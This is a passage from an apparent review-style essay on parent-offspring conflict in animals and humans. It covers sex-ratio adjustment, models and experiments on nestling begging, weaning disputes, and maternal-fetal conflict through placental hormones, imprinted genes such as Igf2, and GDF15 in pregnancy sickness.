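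Crowther and colleagues tested the oldest prediction, that parents should produce whichever sex is rarer, in painted turtles. The turtles' eggs develop into males in cool nests and females in warm ones, so a mother can influence the sex of her young by where and when she digs. The researchers stocked three ponds with male-to-female ratios of about 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3, let the turtles settle in for a season, and then recorded 30 nests. Mothers in the three ponds did not differ in when they nested, how deep they dug or how much shade they chose.

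The experiment could have missed a modest response, since each treatment had only one pond and at most 12 nests. A power failure in the laboratory also turned nearly all the hatchlings male, so the experiment could not test whether mothers had influenced sex through the eggs themselves. But turtles may have little reason to respond. A daughter takes four to six years to mature and may live for thirty, so the adult sex ratio when her mother nests poorly predicts the one the daughter will meet. Two experiments on lizards also found no response to a skewed adult sex ratio, and a third found a response opposite to the one predicted.

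### Do sons run in families?

Human birth records are large enough to detect effects too small to find in studies of deer. In 2020 Brendan Zietsch and colleagues used records of 3.5 million people born in Sweden and their 4.75 million children to test whether genes influence the tendency to have sons. If genes did, people whose siblings had mostly sons would be more likely to have sons themselves, but the researchers found no such pattern. The estimated heritability, the share of the variation due to genetic differences, was zero, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.002.

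Zietsch and colleagues argued that Fisher's principle can't explain the human sex ratio, because selection can't act on a trait that does not vary genetically. Steven Orzack and Ian Hardy replied that the theory does not need rethinking, because a lack of heritable variation today doesn't show that selection had none to act on when the present system of sex determination evolved.

The upper limit also leaves room for substantial differences between parents, because the sex of a single child is mostly chance and such differences would account for very little of the variation. With a heritability of 0.002, parents' underlying chances of having a son could still vary with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Selection could act on that variation, but very slowly. By the calculation used for the fruit flies, a population with 45% males would move back toward an even sex ratio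 by about a hundredth of a percentage point per generation.

The Swedish result is only weak evidence about Trivers–Willard, which concerns how mothers respond to their circumstances. If every mother inherited the same rule for adjusting to her condition, the rule would show no heritable variation, however well it worked. In 2025, Siwen Wang and colleagues reported evidence that mothers differ in their chances of having a son. Among about 58,000 American nurses with at least two children, families with children all of one sex were more common than they would be if each child's sex were an independent coin toss, especially when the mother was older at her first birth. Parents' decisions about when to stop having children can create such patterns, though the researchers tried to allow for this by leaving out each family's last child. If the clustering is real, the Swedish data suggest that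 its main cause is something a mother doesn't share with her own brothers and sisters, such as her age when she has children.

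## Begging and weaning

A mother that controls the sex of her young has to do so before they can influence her, but hatchlings and newborn mammals can call and struggle for food every day until they are independent. Chicks stretch and scream whenever a parent lands, and young monkeys throw tantrums when their mothers push them off the nipple. This behavior is weak evidence of conflict on its own, since a chick might call just as loudly if its parents couldn't otherwise tell how hungry it was.

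### Two models of begging

In Godfray's 1991 signalling model, the parent decides how much food each chick gets, but only the chick knows its own condition. The same amount of food helps a chick more if it is in worse condition. Begging lowers a chick's fitness by an amount that depends only on how hard it begs. At equilibrium, chicks in worse condition beg harder, so the parent can infer each chick's condition exactly and gives it the amount of food that is best for the parent.

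The earlier food example shows why, in this model, begging has to harm the chick that does it. In that example, *x* units of food brought a chick a benefit of 2√*x* and took *x* from its siblings. Suppose this describes a well-fed chick, and a hungry one gains twice as much from the same food, 4√*x*. The parent does best to give the well-fed chick one unit and the hungry one four. But a well-fed chick with full siblings would also like four units, so if begging did it no harm, it would beg as if it were hungry. It no longer gains by doing this if the begging needed for each extra unit of food subtracts ½ from the chick's benefit.

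| Begging | Food received | Cost of begging | Net gain, well-fed chick | Net gain, hungry chick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Moderate | 2.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Intense | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The well-fed chick now does best by keeping quiet and the hungry one by begging intensely. With half siblings, a chick would have to lose ¾ by begging for each extra unit, because it then loses less through its siblings when it takes too much. *One problem, too many solutions* (2019) describes the general result that the chick's loss from begging is proportional to the parent's loss from giving the food, and that relatedness alone sets the proportion.

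In scramble models, which go back to Parker and Macnair's work in the late 1970s, chicks compete for food by begging, and they control how it is divided because the parent feeds whichever chick presents the strongest stimulus. Suppose two full siblings compete for ten units of food, each gets a share equal to its share of the begging, and each unit of begging effort subtracts the same amount from a chick's benefit. If each gains a benefit of 2√*x* from *x* units of food, they beg equally hard and get five units each, just as they would if neither begged. Begging uses up an eighth of each chick's benefit from food, but if only one chick stopped, it would get nothing.

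If one of the two chicks is hungry and gains 4√*x*, it has more to gain from begging. It begs more than twice as hard as its sibling and gets seven of the ten units, whereas a parent in full control would give it eight. Under either model, an observer would see the hungrier chick beg harder and get more food.

Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002), in *Begging for control*, pointed out that much of the evidence cited for honest signalling fits offspring control equally well. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) complained that the models generally made no testable predictions that would distinguish them.

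### Choosing a chick or feeding the nearest

The models make different predictions when the hungriest chick is small or badly placed. If a parent feeds passively, it should respond to the nearest strong stimulus, so a chick's size, position and vigour should all improve its chances of being fed. A parent that chooses which chick to feed should allow for these advantages and sometimes reach past a large chick at the front to feed a hungrier one behind it.

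Parejo-Pulido, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Passive and active parental food allocation in a songbird*, looked for this difference in pied flycatchers. They made up small broods of chicks as similar in weight as possible, gave half of the chicks vitamin E, which improves growth, and filmed 656 feeding visits at 28 nests. Fathers favoured chicks that begged first and chicks in certain positions, but did not respond to how far a chick stretched. The two preferences added together, as passive feeding predicts. Mothers responded to stretching, most strongly when a chick had begged late or sat in a poor position, as if allowing for those disadvantages.

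In about a sixth of visits, a parent put food into a chick's mouth and took it out again. Mothers did this more than fathers, and were more likely to then feed the chick if it had gone longer without food.

These results fit active choice by mothers, although a fixed rule with a few more inputs could produce the same pattern. Mothers also favoured chicks given vitamin E when those chicks begged hard, which suggests they were judging quality as well as hunger. Time in the nest box may explain why mothers and fathers differed, since mothers stayed for 29 seconds on average and fathers for 12. If so, parents at the same nest feed by different rules, and neither model describes the whole family.

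### How much a parent can learn

Parents respond to calls. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put a single blackbird chick, about the size of a young cuckoo, into reed warbler nests. The warblers brought it less food than they bring to a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest added the calls of a cuckoo or of a whole brood of reed warblers, they brought as much as they bring to a cuckoo. The warblers therefore use calls as a cue to the brood's needs, which a cuckoo can exploit. Science News reports that pigeons and canaries also give more food to young that beg more or have gone hungry, while one study of red-winged blackbirds found that more intense begging had no effect.

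Godfray's equilibrium requires each level of need to have its own level of begging. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, measured how close spotless starlings come to this. They filmed wild broods, and they took six-day-old chicks into the laboratory and played them a recording of a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. In the laboratory, 19% of displays included a full upright stretch after 30 minutes, 36% after 60 and 48% after 90.

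The trend is clear, but a single display reveals little about a chick's hunger. In the wild broods, knowing both a chick's posture and its place in the begging order would have reduced a parent's uncertainty about when the chick last ate by only about 4%. Chicks usually went straight to their highest posture and then sank back, so intermediate postures mostly marked the end of a display rather than intermediate hunger. Parents delivered food about four seconds after arriving on average, too soon to use the length of the display, which typically lasted 13 seconds in the laboratory.

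This is strong evidence against an exact signal of hunger in starlings, but weaker evidence that parents feed badly, since they come back many times a day and can correct a mistake on the next visit. A chick's need also depends on more than the time since its last meal. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido favour models with "pooling", in which chicks in several conditions beg alike and the parent can tell only the very hungry from the nearly full. Some parts of the display may serve mainly to get the parent's attention.

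### Does honest begging have to be costly?

Both models assume that begging harms the chick in some way, but biologists have had trouble detecting the harm. Begging raises the metabolic rate of European starling chicks by 8% and that of tree swallow chicks by 42%, which is less than such a vigorous display would suggest. Lichtenstein and Dearborn called the evidence for direct harm surprisingly weak. However, energy use is only an indirect measure, because selection depends on how much begging reduces a chick's chances of surviving and breeding.

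Growth is a somewhat better measure of whether begging harms chicks. Kilner (2001), in *A growth cost of begging in captive canary chicks*, found that extra begging impaired the chicks' growth. Short experiments may miss such effects. In *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014) made some house sparrow chicks beg for longer than others over five days and gave all of them the same amount of food. They found harmful effects that short-term studies had not found.

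In the signalling model, exaggerated begging has to harm a chick more than the extra food helps it. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* describes a direct attempt to test this in southern shrikes. The experimenters made two groups of chicks beg intensely and gave one group about 25% more food. The extra food did not make up for the damage to the chicks' immune response. This is the right comparison for testing the model, but the experimenters chose the amount of extra food, and a chick in the wild might get more or less from its parents for the same effort.

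Finding that begging harms chicks doesn't show that it is a signal either, because scramble competition between siblings would also harm them. *Begging efficiency rather than food received causes brood size effect on growth* reports an experiment that moved zebra finch chicks into small and large broods. The chicks in large broods grew less well because their begging was less efficient, not because they received less food. This would be expected if competition between siblings wastes energy.

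Theorists have meanwhile found several ways for begging to be honest without harming the chick. The simplest applies when chicks' conditions differ greatly. Suppose a starving chick gains 8√*x* from *x* units of food, four times as much as a well-fed one, so its parent does best to give it 16 units. If a well-fed chick lied and took 16 units, it would gain 8 but lose 8 through its full siblings, for a net gain of zero. It nets 1.5 by keeping quiet, so it has no reason to lie even if begging does it no harm. Begging needs to be harmful to stay honest only when it signals finer distinctions, such as the one between needing one unit and needing four. This fits the starlings fairly well, because their begging mostly distinguishes extremes.

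Honest chicks may also avoid a cost that dishonest ones would incur. *One problem, too many solutions* identifies a key assumption in Godfray's model, that the cost of a signal doesn't depend on the chick's condition. Suppose instead that, in the first example, intense begging cost a well-fed chick more than ½ and a hungry chick nothing. Then only the hungry chick would beg for four units. An experimenter who measured the cost in hungry chicks would find none, even though the potential cost was deterring the well-fed ones. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido say that recent theory emphasizes these incentives more than the costs that honest animals actually incur.

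*Juvenile honest food solicitation and parental investment as a life history strategy* (Garay, Csiszár and colleagues, 2018) proposes a benefit of honest begging that doesn't depend on relatedness. In its model, begging does a chick no harm, and parents choose at random which begging chick to feed. If chicks beg only when hungry, those that have just eaten drop out and the food is spread more evenly. With 1,500 food items for five chicks that each need roughly 280 to survive, an average of up to 4.72 chicks survive in honest families, compared with 4.45 where all the chicks beg constantly. When there isn't enough food for all of them, more survive under constant begging, because an uneven division gives some chicks enough. But the model assumes asexual reproduction, so all the chicks in a nest normally behave alike. It therefore compares honest families with dishonest ones and leaves out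 the case Trivers's theory is about, a greedy chick among restrained siblings.

Honest begging can also leave both parent and chicks worse off than no begging. If chicks' conditions are spread evenly between the well-fed and hungry extremes in the first example, honest begging gives the parent an average net gain of 1.67. A parent that ignored begging and gave every chick 2.25 units would gain 2.25, and the chicks would do better on average too. Silence is also an equilibrium, because no chick gains by begging to a parent that doesn't respond. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues, whose simulated populations drifted away from Godfray's equilibrium, found a continuous range of equilibria between full signalling and none, with fitness highest where the fewest chicks signal. Strategic reasoning alone doesn't predict where in this range a species will settle.

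### Who controls the food in burying beetles

Burying beetle larvae beg by touching a parent with their legs, and the parent regurgitates food for them. Both begging and feeding peak about a day after hatching and have nearly stopped by the third day. In an undisturbed family, an observer cannot tell whether the mother is following her own timetable or the larvae's.

Mäenpää and Smiseth (2020), in *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring in a burying beetle*, separated the mother's influence on feeding from the larvae's by giving each mother a new foster brood every 24 hours. Some mothers always had young larvae, some middle-aged larvae and some larvae close to independence, while control mothers had broods that aged normally. Feeding should have risen and fallen on the usual schedule, whatever the age of the brood, if mothers had full control, and stayed at the level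 typical of the larvae's age if larvae did. Mothers adjusted their feeding to the age of the larvae, but also fed them differently depending on how long they had been caring for young, so neither side had full control.

Mäenpää and Smiseth conclude that control is mutual, but in their experiment control means influence over behaviour, which isn't the same as getting one's way in a conflict. A mother that feeds young larvae more may be doing what is best for her, because young larvae need more help.

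The 2022 experiment by Sahm and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the outcome is nearer the mother's optimum or the offspring's, because it counted the mother's young as well as recording her behaviour. Among mothers with a male partner, one larva did not stop most from laying again, but five did. Even those that stopped at five raised fewer young than paired mothers given no larvae. By this measure, the outcome was nearer the offspring's optimum with either one parent or two, though less so with two. In a second, smaller experiment, the first larvae grew heavier when their mother did not lay again, which is further evidence that their interests differed from hers.

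The result may not hold for other insects. Sahm and colleagues mention an earwig experiment that found a similar conflict at the egg stage but none after hatching.

### Hungry chicks and large ones

Under both models of begging, the chick that begs hardest should get the most food, but in some birds it doesn't. A hoopoe mother, for example, may push food into the beak of a large, silent chick while a smaller one begs beside it.

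Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) combined 306 studies of 143 bird species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*. On average, parents favoured the chicks that begged most, but in 17 of the 61 species with suitable data they did not. Large chicks did well in almost every species, and parents gave more food to smaller chicks in only two of 120.

Caro and colleagues thought that the difference depended on whether parents could expect to feed the whole brood. If each of two chicks needs five units to survive and the parent can find twelve, it should feed whichever chick is behind. If it can find only eight, dividing them equally kills both chicks, so the parent does better to feed the stronger one. *Food supply and provisioning behavior of parents*, a 2023 study of hoopoes, explains that where food is unpredictable, birds lay more eggs than they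 can usually support and start incubating before the last egg is laid, so that the late chicks are small and die first in a bad year.

The comparison mostly supported this. In species that usually raise the whole brood, chicks in worse condition begged more. In species that often lose chicks, begging was unrelated to condition, but chicks in better condition had more colourful mouths. Across species, parents paid more attention to begging when conditions were good for their population, and more to size and mouth colour when conditions were poor. The same change can occur within a species. Alpine swifts that breed early, when food is plentiful, favour chicks whose skin reflects less ultraviolet light, while those that breed later favour chicks whose skin reflects more.

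The signal-of-need model can therefore fit a blue tit in a good spring but not a hoopoe in a drought. Large chicks may win food in a scramble because they are better at pushing, but they may also win because the parent chooses them. The hoopoe mother who ignores a begging chick to feed a silent one is plainly choosing. To tell a scramble from a parent's preference for quality, a biologist still has to watch how the parent treats chicks whose size and begging conflict, as in the flycatchers.

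The figure of 17 species also calls for some caution. Caro and colleagues estimate that only 23% of the variation in parents' response to begging reflects real differences, so several of the 17 may look unresponsive by chance. They also point out that when food is scarce, all the chicks may beg hard, leaving parents few differences to respond to. Still, chance would not produce opposite trends for begging and size as conditions worsened.

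None of this tests the role of relatedness, which distinguishes Trivers's theory from a general account of feeding under uncertainty. James Briskie and colleagues tested it in 1994 by comparing songbird species. Nestlings called more loudly in species whose broods more often had several fathers, as expected if chicks are greedier when their nestmates are half siblings. However, *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* (2017) compared how well begging reflects chicks' condition across bird species and found no support for the related idea that closer kinship makes begging more honest. Food supply has so far explained more of the differences between birds than relatedness has.

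### The dispute over weaning

Trivers made weaning his main example of conflict in mammals. As a young animal grows, milk does it less good, but suckling still reduces the number of later young its mother can expect to have. Suppose that each further month of suckling reduces that number by 0.10, and that it raises the infant's chance of survival by 0.30 at six months old, a benefit that shrinks by 0.02 each month. The mother should stop at 16 months, when benefit equals cost. An infant that expects full siblings should want to continue until the benefit is half the cost, at 18½ months, and one that expects half siblings until nearly 20 months. Both mother and infant gain from continuing before 16 months and from stopping after 20. Trivers predicted that they would quarrel in between, and that young too weak to force their mothers would use psychological tactics, such as acting younger than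 they were.

*Baboon Mothers and Infants* (1980), Jeanne Altmann's study of yellow baboons at Amboseli in Kenya, offers another explanation of the quarrels. A baboon mother spends much of the day walking and feeding, and an infant on the nipple gets in her way. If she pushes it off while she forages and lets it suckle while she rests, it will protest until it learns the routine. Both may then be better off, because a mother who feeds well makes more milk. On this account, mother and infant disagree about when to suckle during the day, but may not disagree about how much or for how many months.

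In 1994 Patrick Bateson similarly argued that mothers and young monitor each other. A mother may refuse her infant milk to learn from its protests whether it can manage without it. The young also gain by noticing when their mother is in trouble. Bateson and colleagues had found that kittens played more if their mothers were on short rations while nursing, which he interpreted as preparation for early independence. On this view, mothers may refuse milk and young may throw tantrums even if the same weaning date would be best for both, because neither knows that date in advance.

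Mother and infant can negotiate a daily timetable and still disagree about when weaning should end, so this objection doesn't refute Trivers. But it does mean that a count of tantrums isn't evidence for either side. As with the beetles, the better test is whether refusals leave the current young worse off and let the mother raise more young later.

A quarrel can easily fall short of this, as it does in free-ranging dogs. In *Selfish mothers indeed! Resource-dependent conflict over extended parental care in free-ranging dogs*, Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2015) offered pieces of raw chicken to 16 mothers and their pups in West Bengal when the pups were 8 to 13 weeks old, and compared the results with an earlier experiment using bread and biscuits. Mothers competed with their pups over more of the food as the pups grew, and over far more of the chicken than of the biscuits. According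 to the lines they fitted to the data, a mother left her pups about a third as many pieces of chicken as of biscuit without a contest.

Paul and colleagues call this a selfish strategy that should increase the number of young a mother raises over her life. Each piece of chicken had about one and a half times the energy of a biscuit and 20 times the protein, so the uncontested chicken gave the pups half as much energy as the biscuits but nearly seven times as much protein. It is unclear whether energy or protein matters more to a pup. The mothers' condition improved over the six weeks, which might help their next litter, but the experiment doesn't show that the pups suffered or that later litters gained. On its own, it mainly shows that mothers and pups fight over meat, as two hungry animals will whatever their relatedness.

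Rhesus macaques provide more direct evidence about the mother's side of the conflict. In 1989, Montserrat Gomendio reported that mothers whose infants suckled often during the mating season were less likely to conceive. Continued suckling therefore probably reduces a mother's chance of conceiving again, but the finding doesn't show what the infant would gain from it. The association could also arise because mothers in poor condition have hungrier infants and are slower to conceive.

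Hormones can show that an infant is under stress, but stress isn't a measure of fitness. In 2022 Verena Behringer and colleagues reported that cortisol in the urine of young wild bonobos rose about fivefold when a sibling was born and stayed high for seven months. The rise was about the same in younger and older offspring. Trivers's theory would predict the sharpest conflict over milk in those near the age of weaning, and little in those that could already feed themselves. The stress may come from the sudden loss of the mother's attention rather than from conflict over when suckling should end.

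The best evidence from apes comes from body size. Melissa Emery Thompson and colleagues estimated the muscle mass of young wild chimpanzees in Uganda from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in their urine. They reported in 2016 that juveniles were larger if their mothers had waited longer before the next birth, and that the difference lasted into adolescence. Mothers who had been short of energy while nursing had larger juveniles, which is the opposite of what we would expect if maternal exhaustion explained the difference. It seems that mothers with energy to spare weaned early and had another baby, and that the older one grew less as a result.

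That is close to what Trivers described, because more care would apparently have helped the present offspring while delaying the next. But nobody knows how much a smaller juvenile loses in survival or later breeding, or how many fewer young a mother has over her life if she waits. If the juvenile's loss is greater than the mother's, mothers are weaning too early even for their own interests. If it is less than a quarter of the mother's, a young chimpanzee whose next sibling will have a different father also gains from being weaned. The interests of mother and offspring conflict only between those limits.

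## Pregnancy and imprinted genes

A fetus can influence its mother through its placenta, which releases hormones directly into her blood and sends cells into her arteries. In 1993 Haig argued that Trivers's theory applies to pregnancy too, and that fetuses have evolved to take somewhat more than is best for their mothers. *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals* contrasts this with the older view that pregnancy is cooperative and that hormones are messages that keep the supply of food matched to the fetus's needs.

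### Blood flow, blood sugar and the first weeks

Early in human pregnancy, cells from the placenta enter the spiral arteries, which supply the lining of the uterus. These cells break down the muscle in the artery walls and widen the arteries, so the mother can no longer narrow them to reduce blood flow. Blood flow to the placenta then depends largely on her blood pressure. Haig predicted that substances from the fetus would raise her blood pressure and that her own body would lower it. If the same pressure were best for both mother and fetus, there would be no reason to expect them to push it in opposite directions, and a rise above normal should be a fault that benefits neither.

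*Parent-Offspring Conflict and the Persistence of Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension in Modern Humans* reports partial support for Haig. Among women with no earlier blood pressure problems, a rise in the first trimester was associated with a lower risk of disease and death in the child, while a later rise was associated with a higher risk. The fetus may therefore benefit from slightly raised pressure, although the early and late rises may instead have different causes.

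Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the second half of pregnancy, is harder to interpret. *Pre-eclampsia* explains that it can begin when placental cells don't invade deeply enough, leaving the placenta short of oxygen and causing it to release inflammatory substances into the mother's blood. Haig argues that a poorly supplied fetus benefits from raising its mother's blood pressure, but a damaged placenta might release the same substances without benefiting either of them. The theory predicts the equilibrium that normal pregnancies reach, and a disease that can kill both mother and child is not such an equilibrium. *Pre-eclampsia and maternal–fetal conflict* makes the more modest claim that conflict over how deeply the placenta invades may explain why genes that raise the risk of pre-eclampsia persist.

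During pregnancy, a woman's tissues respond less to insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood. Sugar therefore stays in her blood longer after a meal, where the placenta can take it up. Her pancreas responds by making more insulin, which would be odd if the same blood sugar level were best for mother and fetus. Haig proposes that placental hormones raise her blood sugar and that her extra insulin counteracts them. The two changes could also be cooperative, with the weaker response to insulin leaving sugar for the fetus and the extra insulin keeping the level safe.

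The amounts of hormone are harder to explain by cooperation. Near term, the placenta makes a gram or more of placental lactogen a day, a very large dose for a hormone. Yet *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) summarises Haig's argument that these growth-promoting hormones have little effect on the mother. If mother and fetus had the same interests, a small dose should be enough to carry a signal between them. In an arms race, doses would rise as mothers became less sensitive. *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy* (Crespi, 2024) adds that losing such a hormone may make little difference, because both sides then stop competing, or "drop the rope". This is weak evidence for conflict, because losing the hormone would also make little difference if other hormones did the same job.

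Mother and embryo may also disagree about whether a pregnancy should continue. The embryo secretes chorionic gonadotropin, which keeps the mother's ovary producing the progesterone needed to sustain the pregnancy. If continuing would reduce her expected number of later children by 0.3, she gains only if this embryo's chance of surviving is above 30%, but an embryo whose later siblings would be full siblings gains if its chance is above 15%. Conflict theory therefore predicts that an embryo with a 20% chance will signal as strongly as it can, and that mothers will evolve to require a stronger signal. Under full cooperation, that embryo would stop secreting the hormone, and a healthy one would need to secrete very little.

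*Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* (Stadtmauer 2025) reports that in the ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys, mutations made chorionic gonadotropin last three to four times longer in the blood. This looks like escalation in the conflict between embryo and mother, but a large dose might also be a reliable sign of a healthy embryo, in which case the mother benefits from requiring one.

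Doctors knew about insulin resistance, pre-eclampsia and chorionic gonadotropin long before 1993, so Haig was mostly explaining known facts. The huge doses of hormone seem wasteful if pregnancy is cooperative, but nobody had worked out how much hormone a placenta should make in that case.

### The father's copy and the mother's copy

Imprinted genes provide a sharper test. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but an imprinted gene's expression depends on the parent, and often one parent's copy is silent.

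A gene copy that a fetus inherits from its mother has a ½ chance of being in any later child of hers. A copy from the father has that chance only if he is also the later child's father. If half of her later children have a different father, the paternal copy's average chance is ¼. Haig shows that the two copies then favour different outcomes whenever the ratio of benefit to cost lies between ¼ and ½. In the earlier food example, where *x* units bring a benefit of 2√*x* and a cost of *x*, the best amounts are as follows.

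| Where the gene acts | Weight on the loss to later siblings | Best amount of food |
|---|---|---|
| In the mother | 1 | 1 |
| In the fetus, mother's copy | ½ | 4 |
| In the fetus, not imprinted | ⅜ | About 7 |
| In the fetus, father's copy | ¼ | 16 |

With strict lifelong monogamy, the father's copy would also favour four units, so the two copies would not disagree. Without it, the father's copy should be the active one in genes that increase what the fetus takes, and the mother's copy in genes that limit it. The cooperative view predicts no such pattern, because both copies are in the same fetus, which has only one set of needs.

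The timing also favours the theory, because Haig and Mark Westoby published the argument in 1989, before anyone had identified a naturally imprinted gene in a mammal. They already had a hint of the pattern from experiments reported in 1984, which had shown that mouse embryos with only paternal chromosomes grew relatively large placentas.

Two of the first imprinted genes to be identified, both reported in 1991, affect the same growth factor in opposite ways. *Igf2* codes for insulin-like growth factor 2, which makes the fetus grow, and in most tissues only the father's copy is active. Mice that inherit a broken copy from their father are born at about 60% of normal weight, while those that inherit it from their mother are normal. *Igf2r* codes for a receptor that captures the growth factor and destroys it, and in mice the mother's copy is the active one. Pups that inherit a broken *Igf2r*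 from their mother are 25–30% larger at birth and usually die, but they can survive if they also lack *Igf2*.

A rival explanation is that mothers silence growth genes in their eggs so that an unfertilised egg can't develop an invasive placenta inside the ovary. That would explain why mothers silence *Igf2*, but it gives no obvious reason for fathers to silence *Igf2r*. The conflict theory explains both, though most people have two active copies of *IGF2R*.

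More recent work shows that *Igf2* affects the mother as well as the fetus. Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism*, deleted the father's copy in mice, but only in the placental cells that make hormones. Control litters were missing the mother's copy in the same cells, where it is silent. By day 16, about four fifths of the way through pregnancy, mothers of control litters had become resistant to insulin, as is normal in pregnancy. Mothers of the altered litters responded to insulin much as non-pregnant females do. Their fetuses had a third less blood sugar and weighed 9% less, although the placentas were normal in size and structure. Levels of the growth factor in the mothers' blood did not differ, so it probably acts by controlling other placental hormones.

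This is good evidence that a gene active only when inherited from the father changes the mother's metabolism in a way that feeds the fetus, but not that the mother is worse off as a result. The altered litters were also smaller, and the young grew up resistant to insulin, so removing the signal completely may be bad for her too. The theory predicts that she would do better with slightly less of the signal. Testing that would require reducing the signal slightly and counting the young she raised over her life.

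Human growth disorders are consistent with the mouse results. Babies with Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome often have too much *IGF2* activity and grow unusually large, while those with Silver–Russell syndrome often have too little and are small. *The Importance of Imprinting in the Human Placenta* treats this as a sign that the gene also matters in the human placenta. Such disorders can show whether a gene increases or reduces growth when nothing balances its effect, although neither disorder is an equilibrium.

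Not every gene fits the theory completely. *Fundamental and unique roles of PLAC1* describes the evidence from *PLAC1*, a gene on the X chromosome, as mixed. In rats, the copy inherited from the mother restrains the part of the placenta that makes most of the hormones, as the theory predicts. But it also promotes the development of the cells that invade the uterus, a role the theory predicts for the father's copy.

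### Suckling and sleep

Imprinted genes also allow a test of Haig's hypothesis that night waking evolved because it delays the next birth. If he is right, genes from the father should favour more waking than genes from the mother.

Prader–Willi and Angelman syndromes, both rare, can result from losing the same cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome lack the father's copies, and they suck feebly, cry weakly and sleep a great deal. Children with Angelman syndrome lack the mother's copies and wake often at night. Haig infers that in other babies the father's genes promote suckling and waking, and the mother's genes oppose both. He adds that babies' sleep becomes more broken after six months, around when many breastfeeding mothers would begin to regain fertility, and that breastfed babies sleep longer if their mothers don't nurse them at night.

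The syndromes do differ in the predicted direction, but this is only one cluster of genes, and both syndromes affect much more than sleep. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome have very weak muscles, which could explain the feeble suck and cry, and many children with Angelman syndrome have seizures, which can disturb sleep. From early childhood, people with Prader–Willi syndrome also develop an enormous appetite, which at first seems the opposite of what the theory predicts. Haig and a colleague suggested in 2003 that by this age children ate mostly food other than milk, so a good appetite reduced the demand on the mother. That is possible, but it shows how easily the theory can fit either result.

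In a 2014 reply, the anthropologist James McKenna asked whether night waking reflects conflict, congruence or both. He has long argued that babies who sleep beside their mothers and wake often to feed may be safer from sudden death. That protection would benefit both mother and baby, even if the waking had no effect on the next birth. Bottle-fed babies wake less. Haig's hypothesis predicts this if waking without suckling is useless, but the same difference would appear if feeding simply rewards waking.

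### Pregnancy sickness

About 70% of pregnancies involve nausea or vomiting, and around 1% involve hyperemesis gravidarum, in which the mother can't eat or drink normally. *GDF15 linked to maternal risk of nausea and vomiting during pregnancy* (Fejzo, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this sickness to GDF15, a hormone that acts on the brainstem. In pregnancies where the mother carried a variant form of the hormone and the fetus didn't, that form made up less than 1% of the GDF15 in her blood, so nearly all of it came from the fetus and placenta.

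GDF15 levels during pregnancy were higher in women with hyperemesis, but higher levels before pregnancy seemed to protect against it. Genetic evidence suggested that each standard deviation increase in GDF15 before pregnancy lowered the odds of hyperemesis by about 30%. Women with the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia have very high levels all their lives, and only about 5% reported any nausea or vomiting during pregnancy, compared with more than 60% of other women. Mice that had already received GDF15 also lost less of their appetite when given a large dose. The likely explanation is that long exposure makes the brain less sensitive to GDF15.

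A small comparison separates the effects of mother and fetus. Six women had a mutation that lowers the hormone GDF15 and raises the risk of hyperemesis at least tenfold. They had hyperemesis in all ten pregnancies in which the fetus lacked the mutation, but in only four of the seven in which the fetus had inherited it. The fetuses with the mutation presumably made less GDF15.

These results explain why some women become much sicker than others, but they don't show that the fetus gains at the mother's expense. Fejzo and colleagues mention a cooperative explanation, that nausea protects both mother and fetus by keeping the mother away from dangerous food. Crespi argues for conflict, citing evidence that GDF15 helps the placenta invade the uterus and raises the mother's blood sugar, and that she responds by making more insulin. Several American studies also found that women who vomit have roughly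 70–80% lower odds of losing the pregnancy, but this may be because weak embryos make less of the hormone and are more likely to die.

Stadtmauer's comparison of species fits escalation better than food avoidance. Placental GDF15 rose 100- to 1,000-fold in the ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys, with no known change in diet at the time. The hormone might still have evolved to help the placenta grow, with sickness as a side effect. Even then, mother and fetus could be in conflict if a lower dose would be better for her and worse for the fetus. But people with no working GDF15 have no known fertility problems, so any benefit to the fetus must be modest or replaceable.

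Drugs that block GDF15 could provide a much better test. Crespi predicts that blocking it in pregnancies without hyperemesis would lead to more miscarriages or smaller babies. If blocking it relieved the mother's symptoms without either effect, his argument would be much weaker. Harm to the baby would show that GDF15 is useful, but not that mother and fetus have different optimal doses. The conflict hypothesis also predicts that mothers in species with high placental GDF15 have evolved to be less sensitive to it, which researchers could test in monkeys.

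### Signals compared across mammals

Stadtmauer, Basanta and colleagues (2025) tested conflict theory on many signals at once in *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy*. They compared gene activity in single cells from the boundary between mother and fetus in six mammal species, including opossums and humans.

If mother and fetus make the same hormone, the fetus can imitate the mother's signals, so theory predicts that each signal will come to be made by only one of them. The researchers found fewer shared signals than they would expect if signals were distributed among cell types at random. This supports the prediction, but placental and uterine tissues do different jobs, which could produce some of the same separation without conflict. Signals made only by the fetus had arisen much more often because the placenta began making them (174 cases) than because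 the mother stopped (37).

The prediction of an arms race did worse. The mother's cells should evolve fewer receptors for a signal as the fetus makes more of it, but there was no such trend across signals in general. The pair that fitted best was *IGF2* and one of its receptors, which biologists already considered the strongest example, and even that result was at best marginal after the researchers allowed for the number of pairs tested. With six species, they could easily have missed a real trend. Measurements of gene activity also miss some ways of resisting a signal, such as changing how tightly a receptor binds it. Still, the best-known case may not be typical.

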